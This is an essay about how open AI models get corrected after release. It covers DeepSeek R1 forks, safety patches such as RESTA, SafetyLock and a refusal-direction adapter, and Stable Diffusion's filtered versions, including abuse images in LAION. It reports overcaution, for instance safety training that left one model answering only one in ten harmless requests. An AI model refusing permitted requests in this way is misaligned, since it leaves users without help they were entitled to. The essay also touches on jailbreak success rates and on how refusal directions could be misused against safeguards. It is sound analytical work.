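Microsoft tried to correct both kinds of fault in MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 it released in April 2025. It trained R1 on about 460,000 examples, more than ten times as many as Perplexity used. About 110,000 came from the public training data of Tulu 3, an open model, and were used to teach R1 which requests to decline. Microsoft developed the other 350,000, in several languages, on topics where people had reported bias. It used R1 itself to write the reasoning and answers.

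*MAI-DS-R1* reports that Microsoft's version of R1 answered 99.3% of a set of 3,300 prompts, in 11 languages, that R1 had blocked. R1 1776 answered the same share, but its answers were less relevant. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test, Microsoft's version produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776.

Microsoft found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a maths test in Chinese, although Perplexity had reported no loss of ability. Microsoft was promoting a rival version, so its finding calls for some caution. If the finding is right, a correction about politics made the model worse at maths in Chinese, and Perplexity's tests did not detect the decline.

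Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, concentrated on dangerous requests. They worked with five smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. They gave R1 harmful requests, told it to refuse whenever it detected a clear risk, and kept 15,000 of its refusals as training examples. Two thirds of these refusals were responses to direct requests, and the rest were responses to requests in which the user tried to trick the model.

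The training reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's score for harmful compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.00 on plain harmful requests and from 0.73 to 0.27 under one method of attack. The models' average scores on maths, science, coding and truthfulness barely changed, and for some sizes they rose.

The models also began to refuse harmless requests. The table shows the share of requests each model fully answered in XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions worded to sound dangerous.

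| Parameters | Unsafe requests, before | Unsafe, after | Safe requests, before | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 52.5% | 9.5% | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| 7 billion | 54.5% | 1.5% | 90.0% | 9.6% |
| 8 billion | 66.0% | 10.5% | 90.8% | 56.8% |
| 14 billion | 68.5% | 9.0% | 94.0% | 74.8% |
| 32 billion | 69.0% | 15.5% | 94.0% | 79.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model used to answer nine in ten of the safe questions and now answers one in ten, a much larger change than the "slight increase" in refusals that Zhang and colleagues describe. This is probably because every training example was a refusal, so the training included no questions that sounded dangerous but deserved an answer. The test questions are harder than most that a library's readers would ask, but a library that installed this version would probably get complaints and go back to the old one. Microsoft's mixture of refusals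 and helpful answers seems the better design, although its model card doesn't give results for this kind of question.

### Corrections in opposite directions

Later in 2025, the Chinese company Huawei and Zhejiang University made their own corrected version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Baptista reported for Reuters that Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before the public can use them, and that Huawei said its version was nearly 100% successful at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. Huawei claimed that performance fell by only about 1%, according to Gizmodo. It published the model on GitHub, ModelScope and other sites, according to TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules*.

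Perplexity and Huawei started from the same model and trained it in opposite directions, and each presented the result as an improvement. Apache's volunteers argued about patches but all wanted the server to stop hanging, while there is no such agreement about what a model should say about Taiwan.

Naseh and colleagues question whether Perplexity reduced R1's bias. They took OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a relatively unbiased reference and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the original R1 or Perplexity's version gave answers closer to it. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1, with its censorship bypassed, as closer in about 70% of cases. This is weak evidence of bias because it only measures closeness to another American company's model. It does show that removing refusals is a different task from making a model neutral. Perplexity chose its 300 topics because China censors them, so its correction was unlikely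 to reveal subjects that American companies avoid.

Removing the refusals is fairly easy to defend, at least outside China, since a user who asks about Tiananmen Square wants an answer. Whoever trains the new version must then judge, for everyone who uses it, what it should say on contested subjects. Outside developers may find it easier to cooperate on how models handle dangerous requests, because Rager and colleagues found that models from different makers refuse many of the same illegal activities but differ strongly on politics.

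The political dispute also makes Perplexity's correction harder to maintain. DeepSeek could hardly accept it while Chinese regulators require the opposite, so Perplexity would have to apply it again to every new version, like the developers of a fork whose patches the original project has rejected. Microsoft could accept Unsloth's corrections to Phi-4 because both companies wanted the model to stop writing at the right place.

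### The cost of changing 671 billion numbers

R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it might seem that only a company with an enormous computing budget could correct it. The computation itself is actually cheap. A standard estimate is:

```
operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens
```

R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters to process each token. For each token in training, each of those parameters takes about two operations to produce the model's prediction and about four more to work out how that parameter should change. If each of Perplexity's 40,000 examples was 2,500 tokens long, the correction used 100 million tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model.

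```
correction:   6 × 37 billion × 100 million    ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 operations
pretraining:  6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion  ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations
```

On these assumptions, pretraining took 148,000 times as much computation as the correction. Microsoft's larger set, with examples of the same length, would have needed about 2.6 × 10^20 operations, or 1/13,000 of the pretraining computation. An AI chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations per second could complete a correction the size of Perplexity's in about 21 hours, if the model fitted on it.

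All 671 billion of R1's parameters have to be in memory because different tokens use different parts of the model, even though most parameters are idle at any moment. TensorBlock's 8-bit copy takes up 713 gigabytes. Training needs much more memory because the program also stores information about how each parameter is changing. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 10.7 terabytes in total, which would take more than 130 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting them for a day would cost about $10,000. Training a small separate file of changes reduces the memory needed, but the whole model still has to be loaded.

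This is a modest sum for Microsoft or Perplexity, even counting several failed attempts, but a lot for a volunteer. The work also requires people who know how to run a model across so many chips. Naseh and colleagues consider further training of a model this size beyond academic resources, and Zhang and colleagues corrected no model with more than 32 billion parameters. By comparison, Paul Walmsley repaired his copy of the NCSA server in 1995 by changing one line.

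Testing takes more work than the formula suggests. Perplexity tested over a thousand prompts and several measures of ability, and still missed the effect of compression. R1's original censorship also varied by language and task. Naseh and colleagues report that R1 censored 99.6% of their questions in Chinese but only 61% in Farsi, and showed no sign of censorship when asked to translate or summarise articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. A tester who relied on summaries would have found nothing to fix. Running a few thousand prompts costs little, but somebody has to choose the right ones, judge the answers and repeat the tests for each compressed copy.

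Much of this work has to be repeated when the original developer releases a new model. A maintainer can reuse the prompts and tests, but perhaps not the answers. Zhang and colleagues say their models kept their reasoning ability because they were trained on text that R1 had written in its own style, so a new version may need to write its own answers. Outsiders might also lack the prompts and other material. The public Tulu 3 examples make up less than a quarter of Microsoft's training data, and Microsoft developed the rest internally and apparently hasn't released it.

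The claim that weights are costly to modify is therefore right about volunteers working on the largest models but mostly wrong about companies. Ten rounds of Perplexity's correction would still need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used in pretraining. If the companies stopped after one round, the price of computing is unlikely to be the reason.

### When DeepSeek released a new R1

DeepSeek published a new version, R1-0528, at the end of May 2025, about a month after MAI-DS-R1 came out. In an announcement quoted by Willison in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*, DeepSeek said the new model reasoned better and made up fewer facts. Anyone using a corrected version had to choose between the correction and these improvements, unless somebody applied the correction to the new model.

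Neither Perplexity nor Microsoft seems to have published a corrected version of R1-0528 or a later DeepSeek model, though smaller groups may have. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *R1 1776* (2025), a page on a service that gives access to many companies' models, still listed the original R1 1776 but no corrected version of a newer DeepSeek model among Perplexity's releases. Perplexity does maintain some of its own models, including Decider, a content classifier that the page lists in three successive versions. The page also describes Sonar Reasoning Pro, one of Perplexity's paid models, as based on R1, so the company may still be maintaining a corrected R1 privately.

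In its December 2025 summary of MAI-DS-R1's training data, Microsoft (2025) states that it last collected data in March 2025 and is not collecting any more to update the model. Its catalogue still listed the model as version 1 in March 2026. Microsoft did correct the model's description, which had said that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked" 99.3% of the test questions instead of "unblocked".

The corrected versions also reached far fewer people than the original. The figures below are from the models' Hugging Face pages, which were saved at different times, so the comparison is rough.

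| Model | Downloads in a month | Fine-tuned versions | Compressed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (early 2026) | 451,884 | 318 | 66 |
| R1 1776 (2025) | 57,030 | 11 | 12 |
| MAI-DS-R1 (August 2026) | 526 | not given | not given |

R1 1776 had about an eighth of the original's monthly downloads, which is respectable for a fork, and Ollama counted another 405,500 downloads in total. But people building derivatives nearly always started from DeepSeek's version. Their models therefore began with the original faults, and any later repair to R1 1776 would not have reached them.

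MAI-DS-R1 had far fewer downloads, even though in Microsoft's tests it was safer and answered just as many of the blocked questions. An earlier copy of its page showed 284 downloads in a month. Perplexity had a two-month head start, a memorable name and a great deal of press coverage, so the gap doesn't show that users don't want safeguards. It does suggest that a better correction won't automatically replace an earlier one in the way Apache replaced NCSA's server.

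Users of very large models also depend on companies that host them, since few people have the hardware to run them. No company has offered MAI-DS-R1 through OpenRouter since 12 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* (2025). The weights are still available, but someone who relied on the service would need a small cluster of chips to keep using the model.

Hosts are retiring the original R1 family as well. Dell now marks R1 as deprecated in its catalogue of models for its servers. In August 2026 the hosting company DigitalOcean (2026) withdrew the 70-billion-parameter version and told customers to move to DeepSeek V4 Flash. A maintainer who wanted to help those customers would first have to test V4 Flash for the old faults.

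## A safety patch that can be loaded onto many fine-tuned models

Perplexity released R1 1776 as a complete set of new weights, so someone who had already fine-tuned the original R1 had no simple way to add the correction to their own model. In ordinary software, the correction would have been a patch that people could apply to their own versions.

### Building models like open-source software

In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2023) proposed bringing this way of working to AI models. He complained that developers never update pretrained models and that people use them until a better one comes along. If the programming language Python had never been updated after its first release, it would lack Unicode support and thousands of bug fixes.

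Raffel wanted contributors to train only a small fraction of a model's parameters, so that each change would be small enough to share. Maintainers would test the changes and merge them, for instance by averaging, and version numbers would show users how much had changed. A "patch release" would modify only some of the parameters and guarantee no significant loss of performance on the tasks the model supports.

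Raffel acknowledged that testing was the hardest part. To test one proposed change properly, maintainers might have to fine-tune the model on dozens of tasks. Even then, they would learn only whether the change was acceptable for those tasks, because a model has no specification that defines correct behavior.

Raffel and several colleagues built a tool for this, an extension to Git, the most widely used program for tracking changes to code. Their tool, described in *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023), treats each table of weights separately and saves only what has changed, whereas existing tools save another full copy of a model whenever any number in it changes. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, one small update took up 0.27 gigabytes instead of 11.4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every table, so its result still took up more than 10 gigabytes. Saving it took about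 13 minutes with Git-Theta, compared with two and a half with the standard tool.

When two people have changed the same table, Git-Theta lets the user keep either version, discard both changes or average them. Apache's volunteers also had to combine conflicting patches, but they could read both patches and see whether the combined code contained both repairs. An average of two tables might contain both corrections or a weakened form of each, and only testing would show which. Git-Theta can list the tables that differ between two versions, but it can't show what effect the differences have. Kandpal and colleagues considered checking for changes in the model's answers but rejected the idea as intractable, because in the worst case they would have to test every kind of input.

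Few people seem to have used Git-Theta. More than a year after Git-Theta's first release, its entry in the software package catalogue Ecosyste.ms showed 131 downloads in a month and no new version for a year. In *MGit*, Hao, Mendoza and colleagues proposed another system for storing and testing families of related models, and noted that a derivative may inherit bugs from the model it came from.

Part of Raffel's proposal did catch on, and many people now share *adapters*, small files of weight changes that a user can load onto a model and remove again. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) counted the derivatives of small models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Together, the four models with the most fine-tuned versions had 2,049 such versions and 847 adapters, but only 51 merges. Even a merge is normally published as a separate model, so it doesn't help people who use the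 original.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety

The town library's two thousand past replies are all helpful answers, with no refusals. Training on them makes helpful answers more likely and may make the model less inclined to refuse any request, although nobody at the library wanted that.

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, measured this effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies on harmless material: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming tasks, and school maths. Then they asked the original and each copy 550 harmful questions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The original gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the questions. The fine-tuned copies averaged 22.2% when the training changed all the weights and 33.6% when it changed only a small adapter. The worst result, 46.4%, came from an adapter trained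 on programming.

Their remedy, RESTA, uses subtraction. They took the safe original and an unsafe copy of it, and subtracted one set of weights from the other. The difference, which they call a *safety vector*, contains one number for each weight involved in the training. They then added half of it to each fine-tuned model:

```
repaired = fine-tuned + 0.5 × (safe original − unsafe copy)
```

Bhardwaj and colleagues could reuse the same vector for all five kinds of fine-tuning. Harmful answers fell from 22.2% to 4.7%, and from 33.6% to 13.2% for the adapters. Performance on the models' own tasks fell by about 0.5%, and by about 2.4% for the adapters. They had used 100 of the 550 test questions to make the vector, which may have made the results look better. But harmful answers also fell on a separate collection of questions, from 10.6% to 1.5%, and from 18.2% to 5.9% for the adapters. *LSSF*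 (2026) develops the method further by extracting a more compact part of the vector.

SafetyLock adjusts the numbers that a model calculates while it is answering. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, recorded these numbers in the original model for pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They found the small components in which the two differed most clearly, 24 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and stored the average difference for each. SafetyLock uses these differences to push a fine-tuned model toward safe answers at every word it writes. The stored differences remain usable because, in the cases they examined, fine-tuning had hardly changed them. Preparing a set of differences took 2 to 10 minutes, and adding it to a fine-tuned model took less than a hundredth of a second.

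After training on 50,000 ordinary instructions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the most harmful grade of answer to 30.6% of 330 test requests. SafetyLock reduced this to 5.2%. It reduced the rate for a fine-tuned 123-billion-parameter Mistral model from 49.1% to 5.2%. With SafetyLock, the smallest model answered 98.1% of ordinary requests, down from 99.4%.

In both studies, the researchers had fine-tuned the models themselves. An operator who downloads a derivative from Hugging Face often doesn't know how its developer trained it, or whether that training made it less safe.

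### How the Safety Direction Adapter works

Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology start from the finished chat model that the maker released, including its safety training. They call this model the aligned base.

As a model reads a request, each layer updates a list of numbers by adding to its values. The list has about 2,000 numbers in the smallest models. Han and Takahashi gave the base model roughly 4,000 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones, and recorded the list at each layer just before the model answered. For each layer, they subtracted the average list for the harmless prompts from the average list for the harmful ones, then scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *v*, in which the model's internal state tends to move when a request is harmful. For the small models, the calculation took one or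 two minutes on a single older chip.

Each layer has two tables of weights that write to the running list. For each table W, the adapter stores this change:

```
ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)
```

Here vᵀW measures how much of the table's output lies along v, multiplying by v turns that amount back into a vector along v, and λ sets the strength. The change therefore amplifies the part of the output already along v. Presumably the base model has learned to refuse when its state is far enough in this direction, and a derivative that reacts too weakly needs a stronger signal.

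An example with two numbers instead of 2,000 shows the effect. Take λ = 0.2, the strength used for the small models, and an input x:

```
v = (0.6, 0.8)        x = (1, 1)

W = | 5  0 |          Wx = (5, 10)
    | 5  5 |

vᵀW = (0.6×5 + 0.8×5,  0.6×0 + 0.8×5) = (7, 4)

ΔW = 0.2 × | 0.6×7  0.6×4 |  =  | 0.84  0.48 |
           | 0.8×7  0.8×4 |     | 1.12  0.64 |

(W + ΔW)x = (6.32, 11.76)
```

The original output along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. With the patch it is 0.6 × 6.32 + 0.8 × 11.76 = 13.2, which is 1.2 times as much. In the direction at right angles to v, (0.8, −0.6), the output is −2 both before and after. The same holds for any table and any input because v has length 1, so v·v = 1:

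```
v·(W + ΔW)x = v·Wx + λ(v·v)(v·Wx) = (1 + λ)(v·Wx)
```

For any direction u at right angles to v, u·v is zero and the added term disappears.

The patch is also small. A table with 2,000 rows and 8,000 columns contains 16 million numbers, but its patch contains only the 2,000 numbers of v and the 8,000 of vᵀW. Standard adapter software can load the patch onto a model and remove it.

The factor of 1 + λ is exact only in the base model, because the stored file contains the base's version of W and a derivative's own tables have usually changed. Loading the patch onto a derivative therefore adds a fifth of what the base's table would have produced along v for the same input. This may help, because the patch can supply some of the base's reaction even where fine-tuning has removed it.

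Finding v takes no training, so Han and Takahashi's method avoids the expense that keeps volunteers from correcting a model as large as R1. But they did not test any model with more than 27 billion parameters.

### Tests on public derivatives

The researchers tested 14 small models: Llama-3.2-1B with eight relatives, and Qwen3-1.7B with four. They also tested four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. They chose well-documented models with a variety of purposes, so the averages don't represent the models on Hugging Face as a whole.

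The tests came from 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Han and Takahashi combined the results into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Two measure how well a model resists harmful requests and requests for help with hacking. The third is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that it answers, and the fourth measures knowledge and reasoning. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of the prompts to find v and the rest to calculate the scores.

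| Model | Safety | Hacking | Harmless requests | Ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Derivatives | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Derivatives with patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.7B, base | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Derivatives | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
| Derivatives with patch | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |
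| Llama 8B, base | 64.6 | 74.9 | 35.1 | 36.5 | 52.8 |
| Derivatives | 66.0 | 66.6 | 31.3 | 23.1 | 46.7 |
| Derivatives with patch | 67.2 | 70.5 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen 27B, base | 55.0 | 66.5 | 44.6 | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| Derivatives | 52.7 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 50.8 |
| Derivatives with patch | 58.3 | 69.6 | 33.5 | 40.5 | 50.5 |

The small Llama derivatives had lost 4.2 points overall and 4.9 on safety. The patch added 2.3 points overall and 8.5 on safety, which made the derivatives safer on average than the base. It restored none of the 9.5 points they had lost on ability, their largest loss. So the patch did not really undo the fine-tuning, and more than half of the overall loss was unrelated to safety.

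One of the eight Llama models counted as derivatives is actually the model before Meta's instruction and safety training. It had the largest loss of all, 15.5 points, but it had never received that training. Excluding this model lowers the average loss to 2.6 points overall and 3.1 on safety, and lowers the patch's overall gain to 1.8 points.

The small Qwen derivatives were no less safe than their base on average, but they refused too much. They answered only 26.3% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, compared with 46.4% for the base. The patch made them safer but reduced the share of harmless requests they answered by another 1.9 points. Their average score rose by 2.8 points, mostly because they became better at refusing to help with hacking, but an operator whose users were complaining about refusals would probably not consider the problem fixed.

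Individual derivatives varied a great deal in safety, and a model's description was a poor guide to whether it needed the patch. Some derivatives were safer than their base. Vikhr-Instruct, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 6.2 points higher on safety than the original Llama. A Qwen derivative trained to operate other software scored 18.5 points higher on safety than its base, but the share of harmless requests it answered was 29.7 points lower. But a Llama derivative trained partly on NVIDIA's content-safety data scored 14.2 points lower on safety than the original.

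The same patch raised the overall scores of five of the eight small Llama models and lowered those of the other three by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Han and Takahashi tried to predict this quickly by measuring how far each model's refusal direction had moved from the base model's. The measure was not much use, since the model whose direction had moved furthest gained 6.5 points, while another that had moved a long way lost 2.0. An operator therefore has to run the tests with and without the patch to find out whether it helps a particular model.

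The results were weaker for the larger models, which operators are more likely to want. Han and Takahashi doubled the patch's strength to 0.4 for these models. The 8-billion-parameter derivatives gained only 0.6 points overall, and the 27-billion-parameter ones lost 0.4 points. The 27-billion-parameter derivatives scored 5.6 points higher on safety but 7.6 points lower on answering harmless requests, and their ability scores also fell.

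Some of these side effects come from the choice of harmless prompts. The prompts included questions testing ability and requests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so subtracting their average pushes a model away from answering such prompts. Han and Takahashi tried ordinary instructions instead on two small models that had done badly. Both had lost more than 4 points on harmless requests. With the new prompts, one gained 1.2 points and the other 4.5, although the second model's safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. This seems promising, but two models are too few to be sure.

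### Disagreement between the judges

A larger problem is that the safety scores depend on AI judges that often disagreed. Three judges voted on each answer, and they were unanimous only 22.4% of the time. Han and Takahashi also recalculated the results using one judge at a time, after leaving out a few models with unstable scores. For the small Llama derivatives, safety rose 12.1 points under one judge and fell 0.1 under each of the other two. For the small Qwen derivatives, it rose 2.0 points under one judge and fell 3.0 and 22.0 under the others, while the majority vote produced a gain of 3.5.

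An outside AI judge agreed with the majority on 79% of answers in a test of harmful requests, but on only 52.5% in a test about hacking, barely better than chance. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the size of the gains as uncertain. For the small models, whether the patch improves safety at all seems to depend on which judge is used.

The ability scores also have a weakness, because the small Llama base scored only 16.9 and so had little ability for the patch to damage. All the models ran with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, and they might behave differently if an operator leaves it out.

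Apache's testers rarely had such problems, because a webmaster could see whether a server was still hanging. An outsider who offers a safety patch for a model has to persuade others that both the patch and the tests are right.

### RESTA and SafetyLock on the same tests

Han and Takahashi ran the two older methods on the same eight small Llama models, using the data and files that their developers had released. The table shows how many points each method added or removed.

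| Method | Safety | Hacking | Harmless requests | Ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

RESTA, which is two years older, did as well overall as the new adapter and was the only method that made the models answer more of the harmless requests. The new adapter improved safety more. It is also easier to distribute, because RESTA's vector can be as large as the model when it covers all the weights.

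SafetyLock did much worse in the 2026 tests than Zhu and colleagues had reported. They had found almost no loss on harmless requests, but they tested ordinary instructions on models at least eight times as large, while the 2026 tests used harmless requests that sound dangerous. Another reason for the difference may be that SafetyLock makes the same adjustment whatever the user asks, while the new adapter's effect depends on what the model is already calculating. Han and Takahashi used one fixed strength for each of the older methods, so tuning SafetyLock might improve its results.

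### What an operator has to do

Unlike the early patches to the NCSA server, the new adapter fits many derivatives that have changed in different ways, and their developers don't have to do anything. The operator loads it after any fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning doesn't wear the correction away. The town library could train its model on new replies every year and load the same file each time, although it would still have to test the result.

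However, the file works for only one model family. The directions for the small Llama and Qwen models had almost nothing in common, so each base model, and each new generation, will need its own patch. Han and Takahashi imagine a library with one adapter per family, from which operators would choose. Calculating another v would take minutes, but somebody would have to test it on the new derivatives and publish it. Even within a family, the patch may apply only partly. One of the 27-billion-parameter derivatives had lost parts of its structure when its developer shrank it, and the patch changed only the tables that still had their original shape. That model's overall score fell by 2.8 points.

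The tests also provide little evidence of how well the patches resist determined attackers. Han and Takahashi used fixed lists of prompts and did not let anyone adapt their requests to the patched models. Zhu and colleagues did test SafetyLock against four established methods of tricking a model, and the methods' success rates fell from 70–98% to 2–14%. Neither result applies to someone who has the weights, because that person can run the model without the patch.

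The same knowledge can be used against safeguards, so Han and Takahashi plan to release their direction files in stages, after a review for misuse. This caution is reasonable, but it makes shared maintenance harder. Strangers could correct one another's patches to Apache because they didn't need approval first.

Operators must also choose to load the patch. A company that offers a chatbot to the public can try it with less risk because it can remove the patch in a moment. Someone who picked a derivative because it refuses less than the original has no reason to try the patch.

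## Stable Diffusion: a safer version passed over and an old version kept alive

An adapter adds a safeguard to a model that people already use, but a maker can also build the safeguard into its next version and hope that people switch to it. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. The result is close to a natural experiment, because anyone could choose between the older and safer versions, which were all free to download.

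The first versions, numbered 1.x, came out between August and October 2022. Runway, another AI company, created version 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). These versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, an index of links to billions of captioned web images, including a good deal of pornography. They came with a *safety checker*, a separate program that checks each finished picture and blocks explicit ones, but anyone running the model could leave the checker out.

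### What changed in version 2

Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022, after removing adult images from the training data with a detector made by LAION, the nonprofit behind the index. Some users protested, and one moderator of an online group argued that "an artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything". According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, replied that no critic could explain why it made sense to publish a model that had learned from both sexual images and pictures of children.

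The filter was so strict that it also removed many harmless photographs of people. A model card reproduced by Microsoft lists the threshold as 0.1 and describes it as conservative, which presumably means that Stability AI discarded any image the detector rated at least 10% likely to be unsafe.

The same release replaced the *text encoder*, the part of the model that turns a description into numbers that guide the picture. Earlier versions used OpenAI's CLIP. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION developed with support from Stability AI, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* describes the new encoder as the most important change in the release. Wording that users had developed for CLIP often stopped working. For example, Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, notes that adding the artist Greg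 Rutkowski's name no longer improved fantasy pictures. Some users suspected Stability AI of deleting artists' work from the training data, but The Decoder found that the company had not singled artists out.

On 7 December, Stability AI published version 2.1. The company admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. To make version 2.1, it loosened the filter to reduce false alarms and trained version 2.0 further on the resulting larger set of images. Version 2.1 kept the new encoder, and its filter still removed adult images.

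### Which version people built on

The best counts of derivatives come from Civitai, a website where people share image models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts the derivatives of each version that were tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", which mostly means sexual content). It also gives the ratio of tagged to untagged derivatives, which can be used to estimate the other columns.

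| Version | Tagged NSFW | Other derivatives (estimate) | Total (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | 37,075 | 76,000 | 113,000 |
| 2.x (2022) | 186 | 930 | 1,100 |
| SDXL (2023) | 19,015 | 28,000 | 47,000 |

Version 2 had about a hundredth as many derivatives as version 1. Civitai opened the same month version 2.0 came out, so version 1 did not have years of earlier uploads there.

Download figures support the same conclusion, though less precisely. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that version 1.5 had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the start of 2025. Version 1.5 and SDXL, the two most popular versions there, had 5 million between them, so SDXL had at most about 2 million and each release of version 2 had fewer still.

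Demand for sexual images does not fully explain why users rejected version 2. Some users did blame its safety, including one on Reddit, quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, who wrote that people abandoned it "because it can not generate any NSFW content". Version 1 had 199 times as many NSFW derivatives as version 2, but it also had about 81 times as many other derivatives. If the filter had put off only people who wanted sexual images, the number of other derivatives should hardly have changed.

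The encoder and the poor pictures of people must explain part of this. Version 2.1 improved the pictures of people within weeks and still attracted few derivatives, so that fault can't be the whole explanation, although many users may have stopped paying attention by then. Adapters probably mattered too, because those made for version 1.5 don't work with version 2, and users who switched had to give up their collections. Someone making an adapter for landscapes would also choose the version that most other people were using. If the makers of sexual content stayed with version 1.5, they may have kept others there too, and the filter would then be indirectly responsible for the lack of some harmless derivatives.

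Stability AI never released a version with the old encoder and the new filter, or the reverse, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. SDXL, released in July 2023, doesn't settle the question because it was a new model in many ways. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images by then, though the company did not say either way in its technical report. SDXL does show that users would leave version 1.5 for a model they liked better.

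The filter seems to have reduced sexual use among those who adopted version 2. Version 2 had one NSFW derivative for every five others, compared with about one for every two for version 1. Kamachee and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering works, but allow that other changes to the model may have contributed. Civitai's users are not typical, which may also matter. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the NSFW share of pictures on the site rose from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024.

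Stable Diffusion 2 added a safeguard, but users who switched to it had to give up their old prompts, their adapters and some of what the earlier model could draw. Webmasters who moved from NCSA's server to Apache, by contrast, got the fixes and kept nearly everything they had.

### Illegal images in the training data

A more serious problem emerged in December 2023, when Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material. His team at the Stanford Internet Observatory worked without viewing the images, mostly by comparing their digital fingerprints with child-protection organisations' databases, according to the observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations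 confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

LAION took the dataset offline. Stability AI said it had filtered the LAION data before training and blocked unsafe requests and images on its own platform, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Blocking on the platform could not stop unsafe use of copies of the model running elsewhere.

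At the end of August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version of its dataset. Together with Stanford and organisations in Canada and the United Kingdom, it had removed more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. This was worthwhile for future models but did nothing for existing ones. Each image used in training slightly changes the model's weights, but the finished weights contain no link back to the dataset, so deleting an entry from LAION's index doesn't change them.

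Cleaning the data was like correcting a program's source code without recompiling it. To benefit from it, somebody would have to retrain version 1.5 from scratch. That would be expensive and would change all the weights, so existing adapters might no longer work properly. There is no sign that anyone has done it.

Retraining might not have been enough anyway. In an analysis published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety nonprofit Thorn calls version 1.5 "a uniquely high risk". One reason is the illegal material, but another is the combination that Mostaque had objected to in 2022, which removing 2,000 links would not have changed. Thorn also found that offenders still used models based on version 1.5 more than any others. Thiel praised LAION's work but told ABC News that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

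### Runway withdraws version 1.5

Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining.

An earlier attempt to take the model down came when Runway originally published version 1.5. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove it as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request, according to a Hugging Face discussion titled *Report : Legal issue(s)*.

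By 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway's removal, an account called sd-legacy had put a copy of version 1.5 on the same website. The model's licence allows people to pass on copies but forbids certain harmful uses. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked why Runway's page no longer worked, another user recommended the new copy, which had the same content. There are several other copies. One, described in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, is archival, and its description warns that the model is several generations out of date.

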